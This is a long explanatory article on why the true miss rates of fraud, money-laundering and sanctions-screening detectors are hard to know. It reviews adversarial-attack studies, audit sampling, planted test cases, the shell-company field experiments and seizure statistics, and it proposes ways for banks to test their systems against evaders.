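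When the researchers trained the detector against an unrealistic attacker who could redirect any payment to any account, its PR-AUC on unaltered data fell more, by 2.0 to 6.5 points. On two of four data sets, the defended detector scored below the undefended one until the attacker had redirected more than 2% of all payments, many times the number the launderers had made. A bank that trains its detector against an unrealistic attacker can therefore make it worse at catching real launderers.

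Heijmans and colleagues also tested each defended detector against the same attack method used to train it. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) call adversarial training a highly incomplete defence, because a model trained against one type of alteration is usually not protected against others. The training by Heijmans and colleagues did not include launderers who split payments or open new accounts.

### A Bitcoin market that closed

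Detectors can fail just as badly when nobody is attacking them. In *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) released data from Elliptic, a cryptocurrency analysis company, on more than 200,000 Bitcoin transactions, with 234,000 payment flows between them and 166 details of each transaction. A random forest did best of the several detectors they compared, ahead of graph neural networks.

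A dark market (an online marketplace for illegal goods) closed during the period the data cover, and the detectors performed poorly afterwards. The closure ended the traders' business, and the illicit transactions that followed probably looked different from those in the training data. In the selection formula, the mix of cases shifted towards types the detectors handled badly, although no evader had chosen those types to avoid detection.

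This kind of failure is easy to miss in a test against a simulated attacker. Carminati's attacker changed amounts and times, and Heijmans's changed the recipients, but the closure could change everything about the illicit traffic at once. Project Hertha's detectors had a milder version of the same problem, finding a smaller share of accounts in types of scheme missing from their training.

The Bitcoin result may not carry over to banks. The survey *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) raises the possibility that Elliptic's data differ in kind from bank transactions. The data themselves are also in doubt. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (2026), which re-tests detectors on a related data set, cites a paper whose title calls the Elliptic data set wrong. Any errors in the labels would affect the detectors' measured performance both before and after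 the closure.

### How much the attacker has to know

Carminati and colleagues repeated their attack with better-informed attackers. The table gives the results against the random forest.

| What the attacker knew | Planned frauds sent | Sent frauds that passed | Victims with at least one fraud detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | 50–70% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| The data used to train it | 56–60% | 57–59% | 66–95% |
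| Which details it used | 57–69% | 52–65% | 66–93% |
| Everything | 31–39% | 100% | 0% |

Partial knowledge of the detector made almost no difference here. It helped more against the active-learning detector, where knowing which details the detector used raised the pass rate for the largest transfers from 84% to 90% and cut the share of victims detected from 36% to 28%.

With full knowledge, the attacker could predict the detector's answer to every transfer and sent only those that would pass. The 100% in the bottom row therefore does not measure how much the attacker stole. Under the plan with the largest transfers, the fully informed attacker stole €7.7 million, slightly less than the €8.1 million stolen by the attacker who knew nothing about the detector. Under the other two plans, full knowledge roughly doubled the amount stolen. The main benefit of full knowledge was that the bank never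 detected anything.

The FRAUD-RLA experiments suggest that control over the payment can matter more than knowledge of the detector. Against the random forest, the attack program's success rate across 4,000 frauds fell from 75% to 28% when it had no access to the history of the card and terminal. Lunghi's team also tested simpler attackers who imitated honest payments, and found that a sample of 1,000 payments worked about as well as the whole training set. A bank might therefore gain more from using details that fraudsters can't see or set than from keeping its algorithm secret, although hiding the history made the neural network easier to fool.

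Heijmans and colleagues tested an attacker that knew the detector's internal settings, every payment in the network and which accounts belonged to launderers. No launderer knows all this, and the researchers present the results as a worst case. The results show how far this kind of attack could go against these detectors, but they are less useful for estimating what launderers achieve now.

### How many attempts it takes

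Carminati's attacker made no trial payments, because the old bank data took their place. FRAUD-RLA had no data and had to pay for its knowledge in declined cards. Its averages can be turned into success rates for successive stages of learning. Against the random forest on simulated payments, with every detail under its control, it succeeded in 45 of its first 300 frauds and 370 of its first 1,000. The next 700 frauds after the first 300 therefore included 325 successes:

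325 / 700 = 46%.

The same calculation gives 88% for the last 3,000. The formula for repeated attempts in an earlier section held the chance of success constant, but here that chance rose almost sixfold.

The program got 15% of its first 300 attempts past the random forest, which was no better than an ordinary fraudster, since the model missed 18% of ordinary frauds in its normal test. If each refusal meant losing a card, the program lost 255 cards in those 300 attempts and 630 in its first 1,000. A gang with a few dozen cards would have learned nothing useful, while one with thousands could have recovered its losses.

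The program's success rate depends heavily on the detector. With the history hidden, it succeeded in 80% of its first 300 attempts against the neural network. Against the random forest in the same condition, its average success rate was 24% after 300 attempts and 28% after 4,000, so extra cards let it commit more frauds but barely raised that rate.

Real fraudsters would probably learn more slowly than FRAUD-RLA, because it received an immediate and correct answer after each attempt and the detectors it faced stayed the same through all 4,000 frauds. The experiments did not test how much of what the program learned would have become useless if a bank had retrained its model partway through.

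### Simulated attackers and real ones

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Sony attacked a detector in the laboratory, using 1,000 German loan applications and treating the rejected ones as frauds. Every attempt with standard attack software failed. The software was set for a detector that rejects any application with a risk score above 0.5, as a balanced classifier would, but the real threshold was 0.192. After the team corrected the threshold and adapted the methods, every attack succeeded, even when they could change only details that an applicant controls.

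The team then altered 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted them to an unnamed fraud-detection system in commercial use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six without human review. Those six acceptances are a success rate of 13.6%, compared with 100% in the laboratory. With only 44 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 27%. Cartella and colleagues also don't report how many of the 44 would have passed unaltered, so it isn't clear how much of the 13.6% was due to the alterations.

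The team assumed that the attacker had the system's training data, which few criminals could obtain. But they also limited the attack by making only one batch of attempts, rather than using the results to improve further attempts. They thought that aiming for lower risk scores would have got more transactions through.

Doytshman and colleagues describe another attack, which reduced the precision of the detector at the Chinese shopping site Taobao from nearly 90% to as little as 20%. Precision is an awkward measure of evasion, but it allows a rough estimate. A detector with 90% precision makes 10 false alarms for every 90 frauds it catches. If the false alarms stayed at 10, 20% precision would mean only 2.5 catches, so about 97% of the frauds it used to catch would have passed.

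Many real fraudsters seem to put in much less effort than the simulated ones. FRAUD-RLA, by Lunghi and colleagues, cites earlier research in which most fraudsters ignored the cardholder's usual behaviour before making their first purchase with a stolen card. Carminati's attacker, by contrast, studied a month of each victim's transactions and needed access to both the victim's account and a data set that banks guard closely. If most frauds are still simple, a detector's ordinary recall remains a fair estimate of how well it catches most fraud, and the attack results apply to a skilled minority whose size nobody has measured.

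The simulated attackers were also more limited than real ones, because each could alter only the details that the researchers had made adjustable, such as the amount, time or recipient. Carminati's attacker could steal a victim's passcode by phishing, much as criminals in Britain do, but none of these experiments included an attacker who bribed bank staff, as the launderers at TD Bank did.

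## Whether the true miss rate can be known

Researchers who simulate attacks know how many frauds got through because they planted them. A bank can count only the illicit cases it caught. To calculate recall, it also needs the number it missed, but those cases are recorded unmarked among millions of cleared payments.

### What a bank learns from its own cases

A bank finds out whether a case is illicit mainly by investigating it, and it mainly investigates the cases its detector flags. The bank therefore knows the true outcome for a selected group of cases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

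Suppose 200 launderers use business accounts at a bank and another 200 use student accounts. The bank's rules flag only business accounts, and its analysts confirm 150 launderers there. The records include only launderers the rules caught, so recall calculated from them is 100%. True recall is 150 out of 400, or 37.5%. If the bank trains a model on the same records, the model learns to treat student accounts as safe.

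Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, trained a graph neural network on five years of Indian retail banking records. In a test on 14,110 accounts, it found 337 of the 373 known mules, a recall of 90%, with 68 false alarms. But the data set counts an account as innocent unless investigators confirmed it as a mule. Ahmad and Deodhar warn that an undetected ring of mules "is taught to the model as normal". They add that their evaluation cannot measure the damage, because it relies on the same investigations.

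If investigators had found only half of the mules, another 373 would be hidden among the supposedly innocent accounts. The model flagged 405 accounts, 68 of which were counted as false alarms. Its recall would be 45% if none of those 68 were undiscovered mules, and 54% (405 out of 746) if all of them were. The 90% therefore measures recall on the kind of mule that investigators already find. A detector that was better than the investigators would be penalised on the same data, because its extra catches would count as false alarms.

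### Victims who complain, and payments that nobody reports

Payment fraud is the easiest of these crimes to measure, because victims usually complain, but their complaints arrive late. Suppose a bank stops 80 card frauds in March, and by the end of the month cardholders have reported another 10 that it missed. Recall appears to be 80 out of 90, or 89%. By the end of May, the reports for March have risen to 40, and the estimate of recall has fallen to 80 out of 120, or 67%. Waiting for complaints gives the bank a more accurate figure, but only for fraud that happened two months earlier. Some victims also never complain, perhaps because the sum was small or because they are ashamed of having been deceived.

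Banks rarely receive complaints about laundering or sanctions breaches. Even the people whom the original crime harmed don't know which bank the launderer used.

Most firms can learn little from their own sanctions cases. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that 95% of firms that said they used automated or repeat screening had found no true match among their customers since 2022. For payments, 98% had found none. Most of these firms probably have no sanctioned customers. But a firm whose screening doesn't work would also report zero, and recall is undefined when there are no catches and no known misses.

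Misses can take years to come to light. Of the suspected breaches that firms reported to the FCA in 2025, 35% concerned activity before that year, so the count for any one year keeps growing after it ends. Firms took an average of 116 days to report a possible breach after identifying it, not counting the time before anyone noticed. One wholesale bank learned only from a later internal review that a faulty data feed had left a set of transactions unscreened for an extended period. Another bank stopped a payment for controlled goods bound for Russia, searched its history for the same parties, and found a similar payment it had let through. Such a search finds misses that resemble a known case, which are probably not typical of all misses.

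### Auditing a random sample

A bank could get a fair estimate by picking cleared payments at random and investigating them as thoroughly as it investigates alerts. Take an invented bank that catches 900 illicit payments in a year and clears 10 million others. Its investigators examine 10,000 of the cleared payments and find 3 that are illicit. Each payment in the sample stands for 1,000 cleared ones, so

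estimated misses = 3 × 1,000 = 3,000

estimated recall = 900 / (900 + 3,000) = 23%.

Three is a small number, and a second sample could easily contain one illicit payment or six. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, finding three is consistent at 95% confidence with an average of about 0.62 to 8.8 illicit payments per sample.

| | Average per sample | Misses | Recall |
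|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.62 | about 600 | 59% |
| Best estimate | 3 | 3,000 | 23% |
| High end of the range | 8.8 | about 8,800 | 9% |

The audit would refute a bank's belief that its recall was 90%, but it would not show whether the bank catches more than half of its illicit payments or fewer than a tenth. Even an audit that found no misses would be compatible with almost 3,000 of them, because if the true average were three per sample, about one sample in twenty would contain none.

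A larger sample narrows the range slowly. If investigators examined 100,000 payments and found 30 illicit ones, the misses would lie between about 2,000 and 4,300, and recall between 17% and 31%. At half an hour per payment, the audit would take about 30 analysts a year. Even 30 illicit payments would be too few to give a reliable miss rate for each case type, which a bank would need to tell whether its errors are concentrated.

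Banks often save effort by sampling only cases that scored just below the alert threshold, a practice called below-the-line testing. This finds more misses per hour and is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but it provides no information about payments with low scores, which a skilled evader would try to get.

The estimate also depends on the investigators' accuracy. If they recognise only half of the illicit payments they examine, the same three finds imply 6,000 misses and a recall of 13%. If instead they wrongly label one innocent payment in 5,000 as illicit, two of the three finds are probably mistakes, and recall is nearer 47%. Errors that would hardly matter in an ordinary alert queue can therefore double or halve the estimate. Ahmad and Deodhar point out that a mule's individual transfers look like anyone else's. An audit of mules would therefore have to sample whole accounts, which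 takes longer, and an audit for hidden sanctioned owners would need ownership records that the bank may not have.

### Planting test cases

Another approach is to create the illicit cases. A tester can enter 100 sanctioned names into a bank's system, knowing how many it should find, without waiting for a sanctioned person to apply. Unlike a benchmark of ready-made pairs, this tests the whole chain, including the list itself, the data feeds and candidate retrieval, so it would have revealed Starling's missing names at once.

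The FCA has run such tests on firms' screening systems, using exact names from the UK Sanctions List and names with minor spelling variations. The alerts identified the right party 90% of the time for exact names and 75% of the time for the variants. Results improved as the programme went on.

As the FCA words them, these percentages are shares of the alerts, so they may not equal recall. If a tester plants 100 altered names, one system might raise an alert on each and get 75 right, while another raises only 60 alerts and gets 45 right. Both score 75%, but the first missed 25 names and the second missed 55. The FCA's figures would also be recall if each planted name raised exactly one alert, but the report doesn't give the number of names that raised no alert.

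The faults the tests uncovered are more informative than the averages. Some systems excluded one-word names by default, some couldn't process very long names, and in others a title or honorific pulled the score below the threshold. Several firms had to ask their software supplier why. These errors were concentrated by case type, and some listed people would have passed screening every time under their own names.

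Planted cases measure performance only on what the tester thought to plant. The FCA's variants were spelling changes to names on the list, so its tests don't measure how often a sanctioned person gets through by using an unlisted company. A mistake in making the cases can also distort the result, as the birth-date fault in Huyut's synthetic customers did. And firms can fix the faults a test reveals without improving much elsewhere, so a rising score can overstate their progress.

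### Posing as a customer

Researchers outside a bank can plant cases too, by pretending to be customers. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily a criminal could buy a company that couldn't be traced to its owner. International rules require the firms that form companies to identify their customers. The researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 such firms in 182 countries, requesting a company and asking which identity documents they would need.

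Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. The researchers assigned the emails at random so they could compare how firms responded to different customers. The table covers the international sample, which contained only a few American firms.

| Customer in the email | Emails | No reply | Offered a company without identification | Emails needed per offer |
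|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant from a low-risk country | 1,118 | 45% | 8.7% | 12 |
| Government procurement consultant from a country with high corruption | 429 | 54% | 8.9% | 11 |
| Consultant to Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, from a country associated with terrorism | 425 | 58% | 5.4% | 18 |
| Customer offering extra money for confidentiality | 381 | 50% | 6.0% | 17 |

Signs of corruption made firms less likely to reply, but no less likely to offer an anonymous company. Signs of terrorism had a larger effect, though sending 18 emails costs almost nothing.

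The correct miss rate depends on why some firms did not reply to the email. If they ignored it out of suspicion, their silence counts as a catch and the miss rate is the 8.7% in the top row. To check, the researchers sent a harmless inquiry to the firms that had never answered. Most ignored that too, so their silence was seldom a response to risk. Excluding the silent firms raises the miss rate for the same customer to about 16%.

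The difference matters most in the United States, where 77% of firms didn't reply but 41.5% of those that did asked for no documents. A launderer who learned which American firms answer foreign emails would succeed far more often than one who approached firms at random. The study measured both a miss rate and how concentrated the misses were, which no bank can learn from its own records.

However, it measured them at an early stage, and a firm that made an offer by email might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. The consultants also did not submit forged documents, so the results do not show how many fakes a careful firm would accept.

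Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in 2020 and 2021 and found no improvement, even though the rules had become stricter. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, they report that 10% of about 5,400 approaches led to an offer without identification, compared with 8.7% a decade earlier. They call their conclusions tentative because the industry had changed and they had searched for firms more thoroughly the second time.

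In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) then formed real shell companies, some with obvious signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and used them to ask the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. The banks made little or no distinction between high-risk and low-risk companies when replying, offering services or identifying the owners. This is strong evidence about how banks treat inquiries, but it can't give a miss rate for transaction monitoring because the researchers had no dirty money to send through the accounts.

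### Invented payments

Synthetic data removes the uncertainty about labels because its designers decide which payments are laundering. AMLworld, a family of data sets from IBM, is a common choice. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 5,078,345 transactions over 18 days, of which 5,177 are illicit. Its best detector reached an F1 of 68%.

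The miss rate here is exact, but only for a simulated world. The designers wrote patterns of illicit payments into the simulation, such as money that fans out from one account to many or returns to its starting point through a cycle of transfers. Shahbazi and colleagues also compared their detector's explanations with these patterns to test whether it flagged payments for good reasons. Neither test would include a laundering method that the designers had not thought of.

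The FCA has made a synthetic data set for firms to test their detectors on. Gosland, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering Project Report*, describe how the team added laundering schemes defined by experts to anonymised records of real banking, then generated new data from the mixture. The team varied the schemes so that detectors could not simply memorise them. It also checked how easily standard methods found them, because schemes that were too easy or too hard to find would have made the data of little use.

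That check is reasonable for comparing products, but the miss rate then depends partly on the designers' choices. A detector that finds 60% of the schemes might have found 80% if the designers had chosen easier ones. Gosland and colleagues list other problems. The method generates each transaction independently, so it struggles to reproduce behaviour that unfolds in a sequence, as laundering usually does. Some patterns in the data may be side effects of the privacy protection. The data can contain only known techniques, and they warn that firms could tune their systems to the embedded schemes and become overconfident.

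Project Hertha's designers partly addressed this problem by withholding some types of scheme from training, but they had invented those types too.

### How much criminal money the authorities seize

Critics of money-laundering controls often compare the money governments take from criminals with the money criminals make, rather than measure how well detectors work. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) report *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) put the proceeds available for laundering in 2009 at about $1.6 trillion. It found that the authorities seized or froze much less than 1% of laundered money, probably around 0.2%, which would be about $3 billion.

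Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) concludes that anti-money laundering controls have an impact of less than 0.1% on criminal finances. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol compares the roughly $3 billion intercepted each year with $3 trillion in criminal funds and more than $300 billion in compliance costs. Pol concludes that the policy's design is at fault and that governments use banks' poor compliance as an excuse.

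Nobody knows how much money criminals launder. UNODC combined earlier studies that used different methods and definitions, and it asks readers to treat the totals with caution. Pol also concedes that the data are poorly validated and the findings "cannot be definitive". But even a large error in the total would leave the seizure rate low. Across UNODC's range for the laundered total, 2.1% to 4% of world output, the rate is only about 0.13% to 0.26%. If the true total were a tenth of the estimate, the rate would still be only 2%.

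A better objection is that a seizure rate isn't a recall. Between a flagged payment and a seizure, the bank has to report it, investigators have to take up the report, and a court has to find money that is still there. Suppose that banks flag 40% of laundered money, investigators pursue 5% of what banks report, and they recover a tenth of what they pursue:

0.40 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.2%.

Perfect detectors would raise the seizure rate from 0.2% to only 0.5%. A rate of 0.2% is therefore compatible with recall of 40%, or with much higher or lower recall if the other two figures differ. It is evidence that the system as a whole takes little money from criminals, but very weak evidence of how well any detector in it performs.

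Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (*No Country for Dirty Money?*, 2025) object that seizure rates, which they put at between 0.1% and 1.1%, leave out deterrence. Money that criminals never tried to launder appears in neither the seizures nor the laundered total. To look for deterrence, they compared how countries changed after assessments by the Financial Action Task Force with how countries not under assessment changed over the same period. Detected laundering cases rose by 31%, but drug trafficking, human trafficking and fraud did not change measurably. The researchers warn that crime data are noisy and that four years may be too short. The rise in detected cases is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect fewer misses or just more police attention to laundering.

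If controls deterred launderers, laundering should at least have become more expensive, and researchers could observe its price without counting misses. Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the research in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive, but they did find that the system helps investigators. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), the review cites American findings that banks' reports frequently support cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers, a benefit that seizure totals mostly leave out.

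### Why counts of reports don't measure detection

Banks and governments can easily obtain the number of suspicious activity reports, but it includes both catches and false alarms and leaves out misses, so it can't be used to calculate recall. It can even rise while the authorities catch fewer launderers.

Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains how more reports of suspected money laundering can carry less information. A government fines banks that fail to report laundering and uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. If the fines are too high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions they barely suspect, which makes the suspicious ones harder to pick out.

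Suppose banks file 1,000 reports, 100 of which concern real launderers, and investigators have time for 200. If they can't tell the reports apart, they should find about 20 launderers. After an increase in fines, the banks file 10,000 reports, 150 of which concern real launderers. The banks' recall has risen by half, but investigators still have time for only 200 reports and should now find about 3 launderers. They would find more if they could rank the reports, and banks could help by recording how strongly they suspect each customer.

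Evidence from Italy is mixed. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that banks filed more reports after the authorities inspected them, especially if the authorities followed up. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, so pressure on banks doesn't always produce the effect that Takáts feared. However, in the model that dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) present in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, a system that makes fewer errors of both kinds can deter fewer launderers.

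The figures look worse over a longer period. RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* (2025), a commentary from a London security think tank, cites a study of Italian reports from 2009 to 2021. One report in 16 gave relevant information to a criminal case already under way, and one in 99 led to a new investigation. The study also found signs that the reports became less accurate as their number grew. The one-in-16 figure doesn't measure the precision of banks' detectors, because a report that helped no case may have described real laundering that nobody had time to pursue.

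## How to test a system that people are trying to get past

A bank can't count its real misses, but it can plant test cases and see which get through. To learn about evaders, it needs to report recall for each case type, let its testers adapt, and record how much effort they needed to get past the system. Each of these measurements is incomplete and costs money that the bank could spend on reviewing alerts.

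### Recall for each case type

Testers list the case types the detector is likely to meet, plant the same number of cases of each, and report recall for every type as well as the average. The lowest recall matters most, because evaders may move to that type. In Huyut's name search, the lowest recall was 69.0%, against an average of 93.1%. The test included only 200 customers of that type, so the true recall for similar names is probably between 62% and 75%.

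The cost rises with the number of types. Twenty types with 200 cases each need 4,000 planted cases. Testers can save money by planting fewer, but then the detector will probably look bad on some type by chance. Suppose a detector misses 5% of every type, and the testers plant 50 cases of each of 20 types. There is a 54% chance that at least one type will show six or more misses, an apparent miss rate of 12% or higher. The bank may then spend money on a weakness that doesn't exist. To avoid this, the testers can plant a fresh batch of the worst type and report the second result.

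This measurement leaves out any type the testers didn't think of. Published penalties are a good source of types to add. OFSI found that in 2022 Citibank's London branch returned six payments worth about £1.2 million to sanctioned Russian banks because the return instructions named only the next bank in the chain. The branch had screened the original payments and still had their details. Testers who planted only misspelt names would not have tested returned payments.

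### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers plant 300 cases and the detector catches them all. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^300. The highest miss rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%.

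If a system misses none of n test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Cases planted, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To claim a miss rate below 1% for each of 20 types, a bank would need to test 6,000 cases without a miss.

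The limit applies only to cases like the ones in the test. Huyut's search found all 600 customers who used an exact listed name, a listed alias or a changed word order, so the upper limit on the miss rate for those three kinds together is 3/600, or 0.5%. A tester who planted only those kinds and left out the Turkish spellings could have reported a miss rate below 0.5%, which would have been correct for the names tested.

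The cases must also be independent. If one simple rule generates 300 misspellings, the software may treat them all alike, and the test is then closer to one case than to 300.

A faulty test can also mislead. Huyut recommends including a simple rule that cannot make a mistake if the test data are right, and tracing any miss before the main test begins. This check takes almost no effort. In the pilot for that experiment, the date rule missed two listed people when it should have missed none. Huyut did not investigate at the time, and the same fault later reversed the study's main safety result.

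### Testers who may adapt

A fixed set of test cases measures how well a detector works against people who don't react to it. To measure how well it works against people who adapt, the bank needs testers who see what happens to their cases and change the next ones.

Their results mean little unless the bank also states the threat model. Researchers distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about a model, from black-box attackers, who can only submit cases and watch the answers. Most real evaders are somewhere in between. A bank should therefore fix the following in advance:

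- the number of attempts and the working time
- what the testers know, such as the name of the software supplier or the threshold
- which details they may change, and how soon they learn the outcome

Suppose two testers have ten days and 50 account applications, and know the supplier but not the threshold. They open one account in the first 25 attempts and five in the next 25. The overall success rate is 12%, but the rate in the second half is 20% and probably still rising. The bank should report both halves, because an evader with only ten sets of documents has fewer chances to learn what works than one with a hundred.

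Having testers try to get past the system is the most expensive part of the design. It needs skilled people, legal permission and some protection for the live system, and real analysts will spend hours on planted cases. It also leaves out methods the testers aren't allowed to try, such as bribing a clerk or using a stranger's stolen passport. If they fail to get past the system in ten days, the bank still doesn't know what a criminal group could do in six months.

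Attackers can also try to overwhelm a system with false alarms so that it stops working properly (Lunghi et al., 2023). Citibank's backlog of alerts in 2022 had a similar effect without any attacker. Testers can measure this danger by planting one true match in a surge of false ones and timing how long the true one waits for a decision.

### Later data

Developers often split their cases at random into training and test sets. Payments from one ring of money mules can then land in both sets, and the detector gets credit for recognising a ring it has already seen. Out-of-time testing avoids this by training the detector on cases up to a certain date and testing it on later ones.

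Testing a detector on cases newer than its training data measures how quickly it becomes outdated as customers, products and crimes change. But the bank must keep its newest cases out of training until the test is over, and wait for late fraud complaints before it knows which of those cases were illicit.

The method does not measure how evaders would respond to the new detector, because everyone in the later data was dealing with the old one. Suppose the new detector is very good at spotting a route that launderers used last year. Its test score includes every launderer it catches on that route, although many of them would switch routes within weeks of its launch. Only adaptive testers can give the bank an estimate of that response before launch.

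### Repeating the test after each change

A later step can cancel most of an improvement to an earlier one. Huyut's second search, which used embeddings, found 22 more listed people. But the date rule then dismissed any alert with a fuzzy score below the old threshold, including most of the new ones. The number of listed people who reached an investigator rose by only two, from 1,097 to 1,099. A test of the search alone would have shown a clear improvement.

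Changes to staff instructions matter as much as changes to software. In May 2022 Citibank's branch told its sanctions staff that they no longer had to request a block on a company's account under investigation unless they had evidence that a sanctioned person owned at least half of the company. OFSI concluded that, with reviews already running late, this made accounts more likely to stay open, and for longer. If the bank had repeated a test of the whole process, from alert to blocked account, it could have measured the added delay.

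The cheapest approach is to rerun the same set of planted cases after every change. Staff will gradually learn to pass that set, so the testers should add fresh cases each time. They should also repeat the test on a schedule, because a supplier may update its list data, or a language model provider may switch to a newer version, without the bank's knowledge.

### Reviewing what the system cleared

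Banks commonly check the quality of their alert reviews, but any missed case will be among those that a person or system cleared. Huyut argues that human reviewers should therefore sample dismissed alerts.

Gemma, the model that saved the most work in the experiment, dismissed the alerts of about 1,660 customers, 17 of whom were listed people. A random sample of 300 of those customers would contain about three of the 17, while a sample of any size from the cases Gemma passed on to investigators would contain none.

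Reviewing a random sample of real cleared cases would be much less productive, because Huyut made about one customer in ten a listed person, while an ordinary bank may have none. Its main advantage over planted cases is that it can find types of miss that nobody thought to plant. For sanctions alerts, though, a bank will usually learn more per hour by mixing planted listed people into the cleared cases.

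### Counting money and effort

A plain miss rate counts a £50 payment and a £5 million payment equally. A value-weighted miss rate divides the illicit money that got through by all the illicit money in the test. Suppose testers plant 90 payments of £1,000 and 10 of £100,000, and the detector misses two of the small ones and three of the large ones. It misses 5% of the payments but 28% of the money (£302,000 / £1,090,000).

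The payments in the Citibank case were just as uneven in value. Fourteen of the 970 were worth about £4 million, a fifth of the total, while the 177 payments for the bank's own charges and corrections came to less than 1%. A bank trying to reduce its number of misses might have started with those 177, which would have barely reduced the value it missed.

Weighting by value takes little extra work, but a few large cases determine the result, so the weighted rate is much less stable than a simple count. Value is also a poor measure of some harms. A £500 payment for a weapon component may do more damage than a £500,000 house purchase, and a launderer can split a large sum into small ones. The bank therefore needs to report both the weighted and unweighted rates.

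The testers can also report what it cost them to get through. If each attempt costs an evader k and passes with probability p, the average cost of one success is k / p. A detector with a higher miss rate can be the harder one to beat:

| | Detector A | Detector B, which also requires an expensive document |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 5% | 10% |
| Cost of an attempt | £200 | £1,000 |
| Average cost of a success | £4,000 | £10,000 |

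A bank can compare this figure with what an evader stands to gain, which it can't do with a recall of 90% or 95%.

The figure can be badly wrong if evaders reuse a method. If a gang spends £50,000 finding a way through and then uses it a thousand times, each success has cost it £50. Costs also differ between evaders. Documents that are expensive for a small fraudster may be nearly free for a network that already controls thousands of shell companies. The testers should say whose costs they have estimated, and whether the method they found would work again the next day.

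### Publishing weak spots

A table of recall by case type helps evaders as well as the bank. One reason to publish it anyway is that banks buy the same software and data. The supplier whose data left out the owner of Deutsche Bank's customer may well have had other clients with the same gap, and one published test could lead all of them to fix it. Buyers also can't compare products if every supplier keeps its worst results secret.

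The case against publishing a table is strongest in sanctions screening. A sanctioned person who tests a bank by applying for an account may lose the money and alert the authorities. A published table gives that person the same information without the risk. The Danish study of secret thresholds also suggests that secrecy can protect a bank for a time.

How much a bank publishes about a weakness should depend on how quickly defenders can fix it. Citibank's branch added most of the missing bank codes to its lists less than two weeks after the first affected payment. A bank can describe a fault like that publicly once it has fixed it, so that other banks can check their own lists. Weak matching of transliterated names is much harder to fix. Huyut's second search, for example, produced only a small gain on the worst type. For a weakness like this, a bank could give the details to its supplier,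 its regulator and other banks, and publish only the size of the problem.

Public research carries less risk than a bank's own results. Huyut's figures describe a common matching method at one threshold. An evader who read them would still not know which banks use that method, or how.

### What the worst case costs honest customers

A bank can always raise recall on its weakest type by flagging more cases, but most of the extra alerts will concern innocent people. In Huyut's experiment, the second search found 22 more listed people but also flagged about 500 more innocent customers, or 23 for each listed person. Many of those customers were lookalikes that Huyut had created, so the ratio doesn't apply directly to a bank. But the search's settings allowed up to one extra alert for every ten ordinary customers, which could mean 100,000 extra alerts at a bank with a million customers.

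Some customers would bear more of the burden than others. If the system is weakest on Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling, the bank will question more innocent people with such names, and some may lose access to their money while it checks. Biometric Update's *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator's problem* describes how the industry came to tolerate false alarms at that level in exchange for coverage. In its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), the Electronic Money Association, a trade body for payment firms, asks the EU authority to weigh false positives and harm to customers.

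The trade-off is less severe when the bank can collect better evidence. Although the second search raised many more alerts, Gemma passed the same number of innocent customers to investigators as before, 0.6 per 1,000 screened, because it could also compare birth dates and the full list entry. But it also dismissed 1.7% of the listed people whom the searches had found. Still, a bank would do better to check its weak types more thoroughly than to lower one threshold for everybody. It could also limit false alarms for each group of customers and then seek the highest worst-type recall within that limit.

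### What regulators require

New York has the most specific testing rules. Part 504, a state regulation reproduced on Justia, requires institutions to test their transaction monitoring and sanctions filtering systems from end to end, before and after introducing them. Institutions must also check that complete data reach each system, keep reviewing whether their thresholds still suit their risks, and control and audit changes.

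The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation applies from 10 July 2027. Its Article 9, reproduced in Springlex's *Scope of internal policies, procedures and controls* (2024), requires a firm to have an independent audit function test its controls, or allows an outside expert to do so if the firm has no such function, but it doesn't specify the form of the test. The full text on EUR-Lex puts more weight on evasion than Part 504 does. Firms must assess their exposure to sanctions evasion and check customers as often as that exposure warrants. Banks must also check them after every new sanctions listing. A firm may not outsource the approval of its criteria for detecting suspicious transactions, so it can't simply accept a supplier's settings.

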